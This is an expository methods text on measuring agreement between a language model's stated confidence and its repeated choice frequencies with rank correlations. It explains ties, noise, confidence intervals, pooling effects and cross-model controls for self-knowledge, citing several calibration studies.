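A rank correlation reduces the stated confidence and choice frequency for every item to a single number, such as the 0.82 that Wei He reports for GPT-5. Very different data can produce the same number, because it depends on how many values are tied, how noisy the frequencies are, which items the evaluator chose and whether several groups of items were pooled.

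### Why order is the right thing to compare

Suppose the model has a preference for option A whose strength no outsider can see. A stronger preference makes it write a higher number and also choose A more often. With $h$ for the hidden strength, the stated confidence $c$ and the choice rate $f$ are

$$c = g(h), \qquad f = k(h)$$

The evaluator knows neither $g$ nor $k$. The shape of $g$ depends on how the model tends to use numbers, and the shape of $k$ depends on the temperature. But if both functions always rise with $h$ and are the same for every item, the two signals must rank the items in the same order.

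Pearson's correlation lacks this advantage because it also depends on the shape of the two functions. The table lists five items with invented confidences and with choice rates calculated from the logistic formula for preference strength.

| Preference strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Choice rate at $T = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
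| Choice rate at $T = 0.25$ | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Pearson's correlation between confidence and choice rate is 0.999 at the higher temperature and 0.83 at the lower one, although the model's preferences and stated confidence are the same at both. The rank correlation between confidence and these exact choice rates is 1 at both temperatures.

The argument fails if one signal changes direction as the other rises. For example, an evaluator might ask how confident the model is in whichever option it picked, and compare the answers with how often it picks A. On five items where it picks A with frequencies of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the model might state 95, 75, 50, 75 and 95. Its confidence increases consistently as its choices become more one-sided, yet the rank correlation is zero. Converting every number to confidence in A gives 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95, which raises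 the correlation to 1.

### Calculating rho and tau-b

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. The evaluator replaces each value with its position in its own column, counting from the lowest, and gives tied values the average of the positions they occupy. With $R_i$ and $S_i$ for the two ranks of item $i$,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2 \, \sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

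Here is an invented example with six items:

| Item | Confidence | Choice frequency | Confidence rank | Frequency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 95 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 95 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 95 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 80 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The four items at 95 occupy positions 3 to 6, so each gets 4.5. Both columns have an average rank of 3.5. For item 6 the deviations from this average are -2.5 and -2.5, and their product is 6.25. The six products add up to 10, and the squared deviations add up to 12.5 for confidence and 17 for frequency:

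$$\rho = \frac{10}{\sqrt{12.5 \times 17}} = 0.69$$

Many textbooks give a shortcut that uses only the difference $d_i$ between an item's two ranks:

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 9.5}{6 \times 35} = 0.73$$

The shortcut formula equals rho only when there are no ties. Here it is too high by 0.04, but the error grows quickly as more items share the same confidence score. If a model gave the same score to 90% of a large set of items, and its scores had no relation to an untied second signal, the shortcut would give about 0.36 instead of 0.

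Published papers give the shortcut formula even when their data have many ties. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) gives it for comparing token probabilities with a six-step verbal scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) also gives it, although the models in that study could only add the word "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer.

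The published numbers suggest that Ni's group did not use the printed formula. The group also reports Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. When one signal has only two values and the other has no ties, the tie-adjusted versions have a ratio of tau to rho of $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. All eight pairs of coefficients for individual answers fit this ratio, allowing for rounding. The printed formulas would have given very different ratios, so the group's software probably handled the ties correctly.

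Kendall's tau counts pairs of items instead of averaging ranks. The version for tied data is tau-b, which SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses by default:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two signals rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number that they rank in opposite orders. $T$ is the number of pairs tied only on confidence, and $U$ is the number tied only on frequency. The formula excludes pairs tied on both.

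Six items make 15 pairs. Eight are in the same order, and one is reversed, because item 3 has a higher confidence than item 5 but a lower frequency. Five pairs are tied only on confidence. Items 1 and 4 are tied on both signals. So

$$\tau_b = \frac{8-1}{\sqrt{(9+5)(9+0)}} = 0.62$$

Tau-b is easier to interpret than rho when there are few ties. A tau of 0.6 then means that 80% of pairs are in the same order and 20% are reversed. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho on the same data, so one study's tau can't be compared directly with another's rho. For normally distributed values, a rho of 0.82 corresponds to a tau of about 0.63.

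### Ties, saturation and a few easy items

Four of the six confidences in the example are 95, but the frequencies of those four items range from 0.6 to 1. The stated confidences therefore don't show which of the four the model chooses most consistently. Swapping the frequencies of items 3 and 5 would remove the only reversed pair, but rho would still be only 0.86 because of the tied confidences.

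For a large set of items, there is a simple formula for the highest rho that ties allow. If a share $p_k$ of the items has the $k$th distinct confidence value, and the other signal has no ties,

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_k p_k^3}$$

In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and those ties alone would limit rho to about 0.82. In Ni and colleagues' study, Llama 2 wrote "uncertain" after 18.9% of its answers to one set of factual questions, which limits rho to about 0.68. The rho of 0.24 that they report for this model is low even against that limit, but comparing it with 1 makes it look lower than it is.

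Ties in the second signal can raise the limit again. If the model states 95 for exactly those items on which it chooses A in every trial, the two blocks of ties coincide and rho can be 1. When both signals saturate, an excellent correlation can therefore reflect only which items the model finds easy.

The six-item example depends heavily on one such item, item 6, where the model states its lowest confidence and rarely picks the option. Without item 6, rho falls from 0.69 to 0.36, and tau-b from 0.62 to 0.33. Removing item 3 instead would raise rho to 0.92. Adding or dropping one question could therefore substantially change an evaluator's impression of this model.

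A larger sample makes rho less sensitive to single items but not to groups of them. Suppose 20% of the items are obvious cases in which both signals are low, and the signals are unrelated within that group and within the rest. In a large sample, rho would be $3p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of items in the low group. That gives 0.48 here and 0.75 for two equal groups. A respectable rho can thus come from one crude distinction, such as that between well-known and obscure rivers.

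Leaving out the obvious cases lowers the correlation, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. If the two signals followed a normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.8, and the evaluator kept only the half of the items with the higher stated confidence, the correlation would fall to about 0.63. A benchmark of uniformly hard questions may therefore give a lower correlation than a mixed one for the same model. It makes sense to compare two models only on the same items, and to check whether one saturates more than the other.

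### A perfect order with the wrong sizes

Ranking removes all information about distance. Suppose a model gives five pictures these scores and chooses them with these frequencies:

| Stated score | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice frequency | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The rank correlation (rho) is 1 because each higher score goes with a higher frequency. However, the scores span only 0.04, while the frequencies run from 0 to 1. The model gives the first picture a score of 0.90 but never chooses it. On average, a score differs from the corresponding frequency by 0.44.

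Pearson's correlation, which is 0.98 here, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it also ignores the units and starting point of each scale. To compare sizes, the evaluator has to subtract one signal from the other or compare their ranges.

A high rank correlation therefore cannot confirm Wei He's main result, that the gap between a model's two scores shrinks when icons replace detailed pictures. Suppose a model chooses the literal picture for some compound in 8 trials out of 10, both with detailed pictures and with icons. It scores the literal picture 0.90 and the other 0.80 when they are detailed, and 0.86 and 0.83 when they are icons. The score gap falls from 0.10 to 0.03, roughly the proportion by which GPT-5's average gap fell, but the model chooses the literal picture just as often. In both cases the literal picture scores higher and is chosen more often, so the rank correlation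 could be equally high for both kinds of picture.

A suitable check would be to calculate the gap between choice frequencies, first for the detailed pictures and then for the icons, and see whether it also shrinks. With only ten trials, chance inflates these gaps, but it does so for both kinds of picture, so a large fall would still be visible.

Even two versions of the same stated number can rank items similarly but lead to different decisions. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated digit-weighted scores for Qwen that had an average rho of 0.89 with its stated numbers. To reach 98% accuracy on film reviews, an evaluator has to set aside 39.7% of the reviews when using the stated numbers, but 28.1% when using the digit-weighted scores. The researchers suggest that two scores are redundant if their correlation is above about 0.98.

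### How noise lowers the correlation

Sampling error in the choice frequencies usually moves a correlation towards zero. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, points out that more observations do not remove this effect. Adding items therefore makes the estimated correlation more precise but leaves it too low. Running more trials on each item does reduce the effect, because it reduces the sampling error in the choice frequencies.

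The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between items. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives a way to calculate it from standard errors:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{observed variance} - \text{average squared standard error}}{\text{observed variance}}$$

If the true choice rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. The sampling variance of a frequency from $k$ trials is $p(1-p)/k$, which averages $1/(6k)$ over these rates. The observed variance is the sum of the two, so

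$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/(6k)} = \frac{k}{k+2}$$

With an even spread from 0 to 1, ten trials give a reliability of 0.83 and fifty give 0.96. This is a favourable case, as the table shows.

| Trials per item | Reliability, true rates from 0 to 1 | Reliability, true rates from 0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

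When all the true rates lie between 0.6 and 0.8, most of the variation among frequencies observed over ten trials is due to chance. Even if the stated confidence were a perfect linear function of the true rate, its Pearson correlation with the observed frequency would be only about 0.37.

In 1904 Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, proposed a correction that divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

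$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the stated confidence and the choice frequency. With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.83, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.70 to 0.81.

The correction assumes that the errors in each signal are unrelated to the true values and to the errors in the other signal. The second assumption is doubtful here. If the wording of an item makes river A seem longer, it can raise both the stated number and how often the model chooses A. Such an error raises the correlation, and the correction would then raise it further. The formula is also meant for Pearson's correlation, so using it on rho is an approximation, and a poor one when many values are tied.

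The reliability of the stated number depends on how it is measured. At temperature zero, a model may write the same number every time, so repeating the request would suggest a reliability near 1. Rewording the request gives a lower figure. On GPT-5, the numbers from Kale's two wordings had a correlation of 0.85. If we used 0.85 as the reliability of the stated numbers and 0.83 for the frequencies, even two signals with a true correlation of 1 would show an observed correlation of only about 0.84. GPT-5's uncorrected 0.82 on the pictures could therefore be compatible with a very close relationship, but Kale's questions had nothing to do with idioms, so this does not establish that the relationship is nearly perfect.

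Corrected correlations can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Schumacker attributes such values to non-random errors and recommends reporting them as 1.0. Chance can also produce them in small samples. Schumacker repeats several cautions from an earlier review by Muchinsky, including that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests and do not replace precise measurement. An evaluator who reports a corrected correlation should also report the uncorrected one and both reliabilities.

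Averaging over many items also reduces noise, but the resulting correlation describes groups of items. Ni and colleagues sorted answers by token-based confidence, divided them into ten equal bins and correlated the bin averages. For ChatGPT on one set of questions, this raised rho from 0.22 to 0.95. The higher figure means that the model wrote "certain" more often in bins with higher token-based confidence. Whether the model wrote "certain" or "uncertain" for a single answer was still a weak guide to that answer's token-based score.

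### Putting an interval around rho

An observed rho is an estimate from a sample of items. The usual way to attach an interval is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near -1 and 1 so that the sampling error becomes roughly normal. *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) gives it for Pearson's correlation $r$ as

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

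with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ items. Spearman's rho varies somewhat more from sample to sample, and a common adjustment increases the standard error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

For $\rho = 0.82$, $z$ is 1.157. With 200 independent items, the adjusted standard error is 0.082 and the 95% interval for $z$ is 0.995 to 1.318, which converts back to 0.76 to 0.87 for $\rho$. With 100 items, the interval for $\rho$ is 0.73 to 0.88, slightly wider than the 0.74 to 0.88 that the unadjusted formula gives.

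*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) tested confidence intervals for rank correlations in simulations, including some with discrete data, where ties are common. With smaller samples and true correlations of 0.8 or −0.8, intervals based directly on the normal distribution contained the true value somewhat more or less often than they should, and this affected all the discrete cases. Fisher's transformation improved the intervals, and the paper recommends it in general.

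For the six-item example, the adjusted formula gives an interval of -0.39 to 0.97. The approximation is crude with so few items, but a different calculation also suggests weak evidence. If we randomly shuffled the six frequencies among the items, rho would be 0.69 or higher in 10% of the shuffles. This calculation handles ties automatically because every shuffle contains the same values.

Both formulas assume independent items, but the choice frequencies for a pair of pictures must add up to 1. The second frequency therefore adds no information, and an interval that treats the two pictures as independent would be too narrow.

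Resampling can account for the pairing. For 100 compounds with two pictures each, the evaluator draws 100 compounds at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each draw includes both pictures of the compound. The evaluator calculates rho for the resulting set, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If each compound also appears under ten wordings, all ten should stay together.

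This method, the bootstrap, can fail when saturation is severe. In about 9% of resamples of the six-item example, every confidence is 95 and rho cannot be calculated. An evaluator should report how often this happens, because silently dropping those resamples would hide how much the result depends on one or two items. The interval also accounts only for the choice of items and chance variation in the trials, so a different prompt or model version could move rho outside it.

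### How pooling can create or reverse a correlation

Researchers sometimes pool data from several datasets or models to get a larger sample. The combined rho can then have the opposite sign from the rho within every group. Both examples in the table are invented.

| Group | Stated confidences | Choice frequencies | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | 93, 94, 95 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | -1 |
| Hard dataset | 68, 69, 70 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | -1 |
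| Both datasets together | All six | All six | 0.54 |
| Model X | 90, 92, 94 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1 |
| Model Y | 60, 65, 70 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1 |
| Both models together | All six | All six | -0.54 |

In the first example, the model's stated confidence is higher on the easy dataset, and its choices are also more consistent there. Within each dataset, however, ranking the items by stated confidence gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by consistency. In the second example, the two rankings match perfectly within each model. Model X's stated confidence is higher than model Y's, but its choices are less consistent, perhaps because it runs at a higher temperature. In the rank correlation across both models, this difference outweighs the agreement within each model.

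Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, developed separate measures of correlation between and within groups for grouped data, such as repeated blood counts from the same patients. The between-group correlation compares typical values, usually the medians, across groups. The within-group correlation uses each item's rank within its own group. The total correlation is approximately a weighted combination of the two, and the between-group part gets more weight when the groups differ more.

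The weights are easy to see in the table. Differences between the two datasets account for 77% of the variance in the six ranks, and differences within them account for 23%. The datasets agree perfectly in their averages and disagree perfectly inside, so

$$\rho = 0.77 \times 1 + 0.23 \times (-1) = 0.54$$

For the two models, the signs are the other way round.

A pooled correlation is sometimes appropriate. The between-group value shows whether the model lowers its stated confidence on harder datasets. Anyone using stated confidence to find the least stable choices within one dataset needs the within-group value instead, and the pooled figure could badly mislead them.

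Tu and colleagues also construct an extreme case with groups of two, in which strong correlations of opposite sign between and within groups cancel to give a total correlation of zero. Each compound's two pictures also form a group of two. The pictures' average score can differ between compounds, but their average frequency is always 0.5, and this mismatch makes rho smaller.

A general preference for literal pictures can raise a pooled rho. If every literal picture had a higher score and a higher frequency than every idiomatic one, the formula for two equal groups would give a rho of about 0.75, even if the signals were unrelated within each kind of picture. The values of 0.82 and 0.79 in Wei He's paper are not far above that.

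### What to report beside rho

A scatter plot with one point per item shows most of these problems at once. If many points coincide, shifting each slightly at random or scaling the symbol with the number of items keeps them visible. For the six-item example, the plot would show four items stacked at a confidence of 95 and two more below and to the left. Colouring the points by dataset or model would expose a pooled correlation like those in the table.

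The other figures are short enough to fit in a sentence or a small table:

| Figure to report | Six-item example |
|---|---|
| Distinct values | 3 confidences, 5 frequencies |
| Share of saturated items | 4 of 6 at a confidence of 95, 2 of 6 at a frequency of 1 |
| 95% interval for rho | -0.39 to 0.97 |
| Rho within each group | Only one group |
| Average confidence and average frequency | 0.92 and 0.75 |
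| Average difference on an item, ignoring direction | 0.20 |

The last two rows compare sizes, which rho does not measure. For these comparisons, both signals must refer to the same option on a scale from 0 to 1, and the evaluator should report the temperature alongside them. The equivalent for a study of gaps is to report the average gap in stated scores next to the average gap in choice frequencies under each condition.

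Publishing the two values for every item, with labels for the dataset, the model and any pairing, takes little space. Readers could then calculate tau-b, drop the easy items or separate the groups themselves.

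## How far the signals agree, and whether the agreement concerns the model or the question

Wei He's correlations of 0.82 and 0.79 are unusually high. Three studies that compared stated confidence with token probability found rank correlations between -0.14 and 0.47 for single items. These figures are not directly comparable with Wei He's, because token probability is not choice frequency, but the gap raises the question of what produces a high correlation. The model may have some knowledge of its own preferences, or both signals may vary with how hard or one-sided a question would be for any model.

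### Comparisons with token probability

In 2024 Kumar and colleagues had six models answer every question in five multiple-choice datasets by letter. They then asked each model to rate how certain the answer was on a six-step verbal scale, in a prompt worded as if another model had given the answer. They compared this rating with the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. The letter's frequency over repeated choices at $T = 1$ would estimate nearly the same quantity.

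GPT-4 had the highest correlations, from 0.35 to 0.47 depending on the question set. A version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback reached 0.25 to 0.40, and the oldest version stayed within 0.04 of zero. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, ranged from -0.14 to 0.15, but they sometimes replied without choosing any of the six steps. The correlation also varied with the prompt, ranging from 0.13 to 0.26 across five versions for the GPT-3 model with human feedback on one set of science questions.

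In the same year, Ni and colleagues compared the words "certain" and "uncertain" with token probability, using four models and short factual questions. Two of their three question sets had 1,513 questions each, one asking for the parents of celebrities and the other for the children of those parents. The correlations for single answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. Averaging over ten bins raised six of the eight correlations to 0.75 or more, but the correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on the questions about parents went from 0.13 to 0.12.

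The lowest values come from machine translation. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, rate their own translations from English into five languages, with 534 test sentences per language. The models were not told whose translations they were rating. They either listed passages as doubtful or rated each word or token with a number or a verbal class. Averaged over the languages, the correlations of these ratings with token probability and with entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) ranged from -0.07 to 0.17.

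Translation makes this comparison hard because the model may split its probability between two good translations, such as "big" and "large", so each has a low token probability although neither is wrong. A forced choice between two fixed options has less of this problem. Ties may also have lowered the correlations, since 97% of Aya 23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2.

The ratings were still about as useful as the token probabilities for finding errors. Marashian and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens it flags. For Llama 3 70B, verbal classes for each word scored 0.17, entropy 0.13 and random flagging 0.06. For Aya 23, numerical ratings for each word and entropy both scored 0.13. Two signals can evidently be almost unrelated and still each carry some information about errors.

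### Comparing a stated probability with a success rate

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated confidence with their success over repeated attempts. The researchers asked each of three open models for the probability that it could answer a question correctly, then had it answer the question 100 times. The questions came from seven sets covering facts, mathematics and general exams. The researchers measured the average squared difference between the stated probability and the success rate, called the Brier score, where lower is better.

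Using the success rate instead of a single answer removes a penalty for randomness that no stated number could avoid. If $s$ is the stated probability and $\mu$ the true success rate, the expected squared error against one answer is

$$(s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

Suppose A is the longer river, and the model states a confidence of 0.85 but picks A in 70% of attempts. The squared error of the stated confidence is 0.0225 against the success rate. It averages 0.2325 against single answers, and 0.21 of that comes from the variation in the answers.

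The results differed sharply between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than random numbers on all seven sets, scoring 0.019 against 0.306 on one set of mathematics problems. On five of the sets it also beat a classifier that Yang and colleagues had trained on its activations. Qwen3-8B did worse than random numbers on three sets, scoring 0.467 against 0.311 on hard factual questions. That score was mostly due to overconfidence, since recalibrating the model's numbers without reversing their order cut it to 0.027.

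A low Brier score does not show that a model can rank questions, since a model could get one by stating 0.95 for every easy sum. Success rate also differs from choice frequency when the model is wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer 100 times, its success rate is 0, but that answer's frequency is 1.

### Questions that look hard to every model

Mixing famous and obscure rivers can by itself produce a high correlation between stated confidence and repeated choices, since any capable model will state high confidence that the Nile is longer than the Thames and choose it consistently. The correlation could then be just as high if the confidence came from one model and the choices from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy, that a model can become more reliable by lowering its confidence on questions that seem difficult, without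 any self-knowledge.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested how much of a model's confidence is specific to that model. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each. The models replied yes or no at temperature zero, before attempting each question.

Two models can rank questions similarly by difficulty and still give many different replies if one answers yes more readily than the other. The researchers therefore treated each reply as the result of applying a cut-off to a hidden continuous signal, and estimated how these signals correlate across models. On general-knowledge questions, one shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variance. The models seemed to share a scale of difficulty and to differ mainly in where they switched from yes to no. The mathematics and coding benchmarks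 did not show this simple structure, and the method's statistical assumptions failed on some of them.

Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and the other predicts that it can't, the first should be right more often on that question. The average tau-b for this relationship was only 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.072 on a set of mathematics problems. Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge, because a stronger model predicts success more often and also answers correctly more often. When they compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the mathematics problems.

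There, it came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason and the other had not. The reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because they wanted to know whether a model can assess its abilities without using them. The distinction may not matter to an evaluator who only needs an informative number. Solving the problem before answering might also help explain the good results for gpt-oss-20b, which is a reasoning model.

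In a further test, they asked one or two models per benchmark the yes-or-no question 20 times at $T = 1$ and used the share of yes replies to predict which questions the model would get right. They compared this share with the average of all the models' single replies as a predictor. The table gives the chance that a question the model answered correctly scores higher than one it got wrong.

| Questions | Model | Its own 20 replies | Average of all models |
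|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific code | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |

The average of all models predicted a model's success better than the model itself did in six of the table's seven rows. The average has an advantage, though, because it cancels the errors of individual models. The result is compatible with the model having a little private information. Yes-or-no replies could also hide differences that a number would express.

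### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked a similar question about behaviour. Their nine evaluations measured, for each school or university subject, rates such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, to predict their own rates, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

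| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, with the test questions shown | 0.24 |
| The model's report about AI agents in general, with the questions shown | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, with the questions shown | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

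Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself. The figure of 0.35 for other models' reports overstates their advantage, since it too benefits from averaging. In a fairer comparison, between single models, a model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so knowing which model had made a prediction hardly helped.

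The form of the question made a larger difference. When only a description was available, a forced choice between two situations predicted behaviour at 0.22, compared with 0.04 for a stated rate. Models often denied any bad behaviour when asked for a rate, which left no differences to rank.

These results are consistent with some self-knowledge. A model's predictions of its own behaviour, made with the questions shown, still had a correlation of 0.12 with what it did after allowing for other models' measured behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Blandfort and Pawar caution that this correlation could also arise if the model read the questions well in a way that the other models did not.

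There is also not always much self-knowledge to find. If the other models' average has a correlation of $r$ with a model's behaviour, and noise would limit even a perfect predictor to $c$, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is roughly

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the share is 0.56. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that it is about 0.04 when the question is which academic subjects are hard for a model, and as high as 0.97 in some tests of whether agents follow company policies. Failing to find self-knowledge about academic subjects is therefore little evidence that a model lacks it.

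The main opposing evidence comes from training experiments. Binder and colleagues, whose work both papers discuss, fine-tuned models to predict their own responses and found that the models predicted themselves better than other models could. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. Self-prediction improved on the kinds of task in the training data, but the gains did not transfer broadly, and the training also changed the models' behaviour.

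The study that most carefully separates shared from private knowledge uses questions about images. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) tested 27 open and 6 proprietary models on 12,855 questions, sorted into kinds such as counting objects or reading text. Before attempting the questions, each model predicted what percentage of each kind it would answer correctly. In separate requests, it also chose which of two kinds it would do better on, six times per pair and in both orders. The study therefore collected both stated numbers and repeated forced choices about how well each model expected to do.

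In the open models, neither stated confidence nor repeated choices reliably identified the harder of two kinds of question. Stated confidence identified it in 52% of cases and choices in 42%, with more weight on pairs that differed more. The average accuracy of the other models identified it in 94%. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception, with 85% for its stated confidence but only 49% for its choices. Its two signals must have disagreed on many pairs, though there were only 21 pairs in total.

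After Kim and Moon removed whatever the other models' accuracy could predict, the correlation between a model's predictions and its accuracy was 0.12, with an interval that included zero. With predictions that other models had made about themselves, it was -0.01. The probability that a model gave its own answers, averaged over five questions of each kind without an answer key, had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, compared with -0.01 for other models' probabilities. Confidence stated right after each answer had a correlation of 0.13. A model's probabilities therefore contain some information about the model that its stated numbers mostly leave out. Repeated immediate choices might pick it up, since their frequencies estimate token probabilities.

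### A control with other models

The same approach can be used to check stated confidence against forced choices. The evaluator collects choice frequencies from several other models, using the same items and prompts. Let $c$ be the model's stated confidence, $f$ its own choice frequency and $g$ the average choice frequency of the other models. If $c$ predicts $g$ as well as it predicts $f$, the agreement gives little evidence of self-knowledge. A partial correlation measures what remains after allowing for $g$:

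$$\rho_{cf \cdot g} = \frac{\rho_{cf} - \rho_{cg}\,\rho_{fg}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{cg}^2)(1-\rho_{fg}^2)}}$$

Two invented models show how much this can matter. Both have the 0.82 that Wei He reports for GPT-5.

| Correlation | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence with own choices | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence with other models' choices | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Own choices with other models' choices | 0.91 | 0.50 |
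| Stated confidence with own choices, allowing for other models' | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Model P's stated confidence tells us nothing about its choices that we could not learn from other models. Model Q's tells us a lot.

Noise in $g$ can make model P appear to have self-knowledge. Suppose $g$ comes from ten trials per item and has a reliability of 0.83. The correlations of 0.90 and 0.91 involving $g$ then fall to about 0.82 and 0.83, and the partial correlation rises from 0.01 to 0.44 with no change in model P. With a reliability of 0.98, the partial correlation would be 0.09. Using several models and more trials reduces this error but does not remove it.

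Kim and Moon's second step is therefore worth adding. It replaces $c$ with another model's stated confidence and recalculates the partial correlation. Noise in $g$ would inflate this figure too, so the evidence of self-knowledge is the difference between the two correlations. The evaluator should calculate the partial correlation for each of the other models and then average the results. Averaging the other models' stated confidence first would make it less noisy than that of the model being tested and bias the comparison against that model.

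The other models should come from several developers, because close relatives of the tested model may share its peculiarities, and the control would then remove some of the model-specific effect it is meant to isolate. The items should include many on which models differ. If every model always picks the Nile, that item shows no differences between models that self-knowledge could explain.

For the pictures of idioms, a simple version of this test would correlate GPT-5's scores with Claude's choices, and Claude's scores with GPT-5's. Both models tended to prefer the literal picture, so these correlations could well be high. If they were close to the original correlations of 0.82 and 0.79, the original ones would mostly reflect the pictures rather than the individual model.

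Stated confidence can help someone find the ambiguous items in a dataset even if it reflects only difficulty that models share. But to know when a particular model will be inconsistent, they need information specific to that model, which other models cannot supply.

### Consistent, confident and wrong

If a model always treats the more famous river as the longer one, its stated confidence and its choices can agree because both come from the same mistake. More trials would only measure more precisely how often the model makes that mistake.

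Agreement between the signals only very loosely limits how well either one predicts correctness. If stated confidence correlates at 0.82 with choice frequency, and choice frequency correlates at 0.31 with correctness, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness could be anywhere from -0.29 to 0.80.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. How often the model repeated its most common answer had a rank correlation of 0.31 with whether that answer was right (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57). The average of ten stated confidences had a correlation of 0.21 (-0.10 to 0.49), but only 39 questions gave usable numbers. The intervals overlap widely, so the study cannot show which signal is better.

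A larger part of the audit shows how common consistent mistakes can be. Students on a graduate course had models answer each question 50 times at $T = 1$. For 77% of the GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of trials, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong in every student's run, although the students wrote their own prompts.

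Some of the consistency was in the letter chosen rather than the content of the answer. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the orderings for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions, in which case the model's apparent mistakes on them were correct.

Models from different companies seem to share other mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them, whereas their general preferences among the letters would predict about 5. Agreement between models therefore does not guarantee that the answer is correct either. The cross-model control would treat a shared misconception as a property of the question. That is right for a test of self-knowledge, but the evaluator would not learn from it that the answer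 is false.

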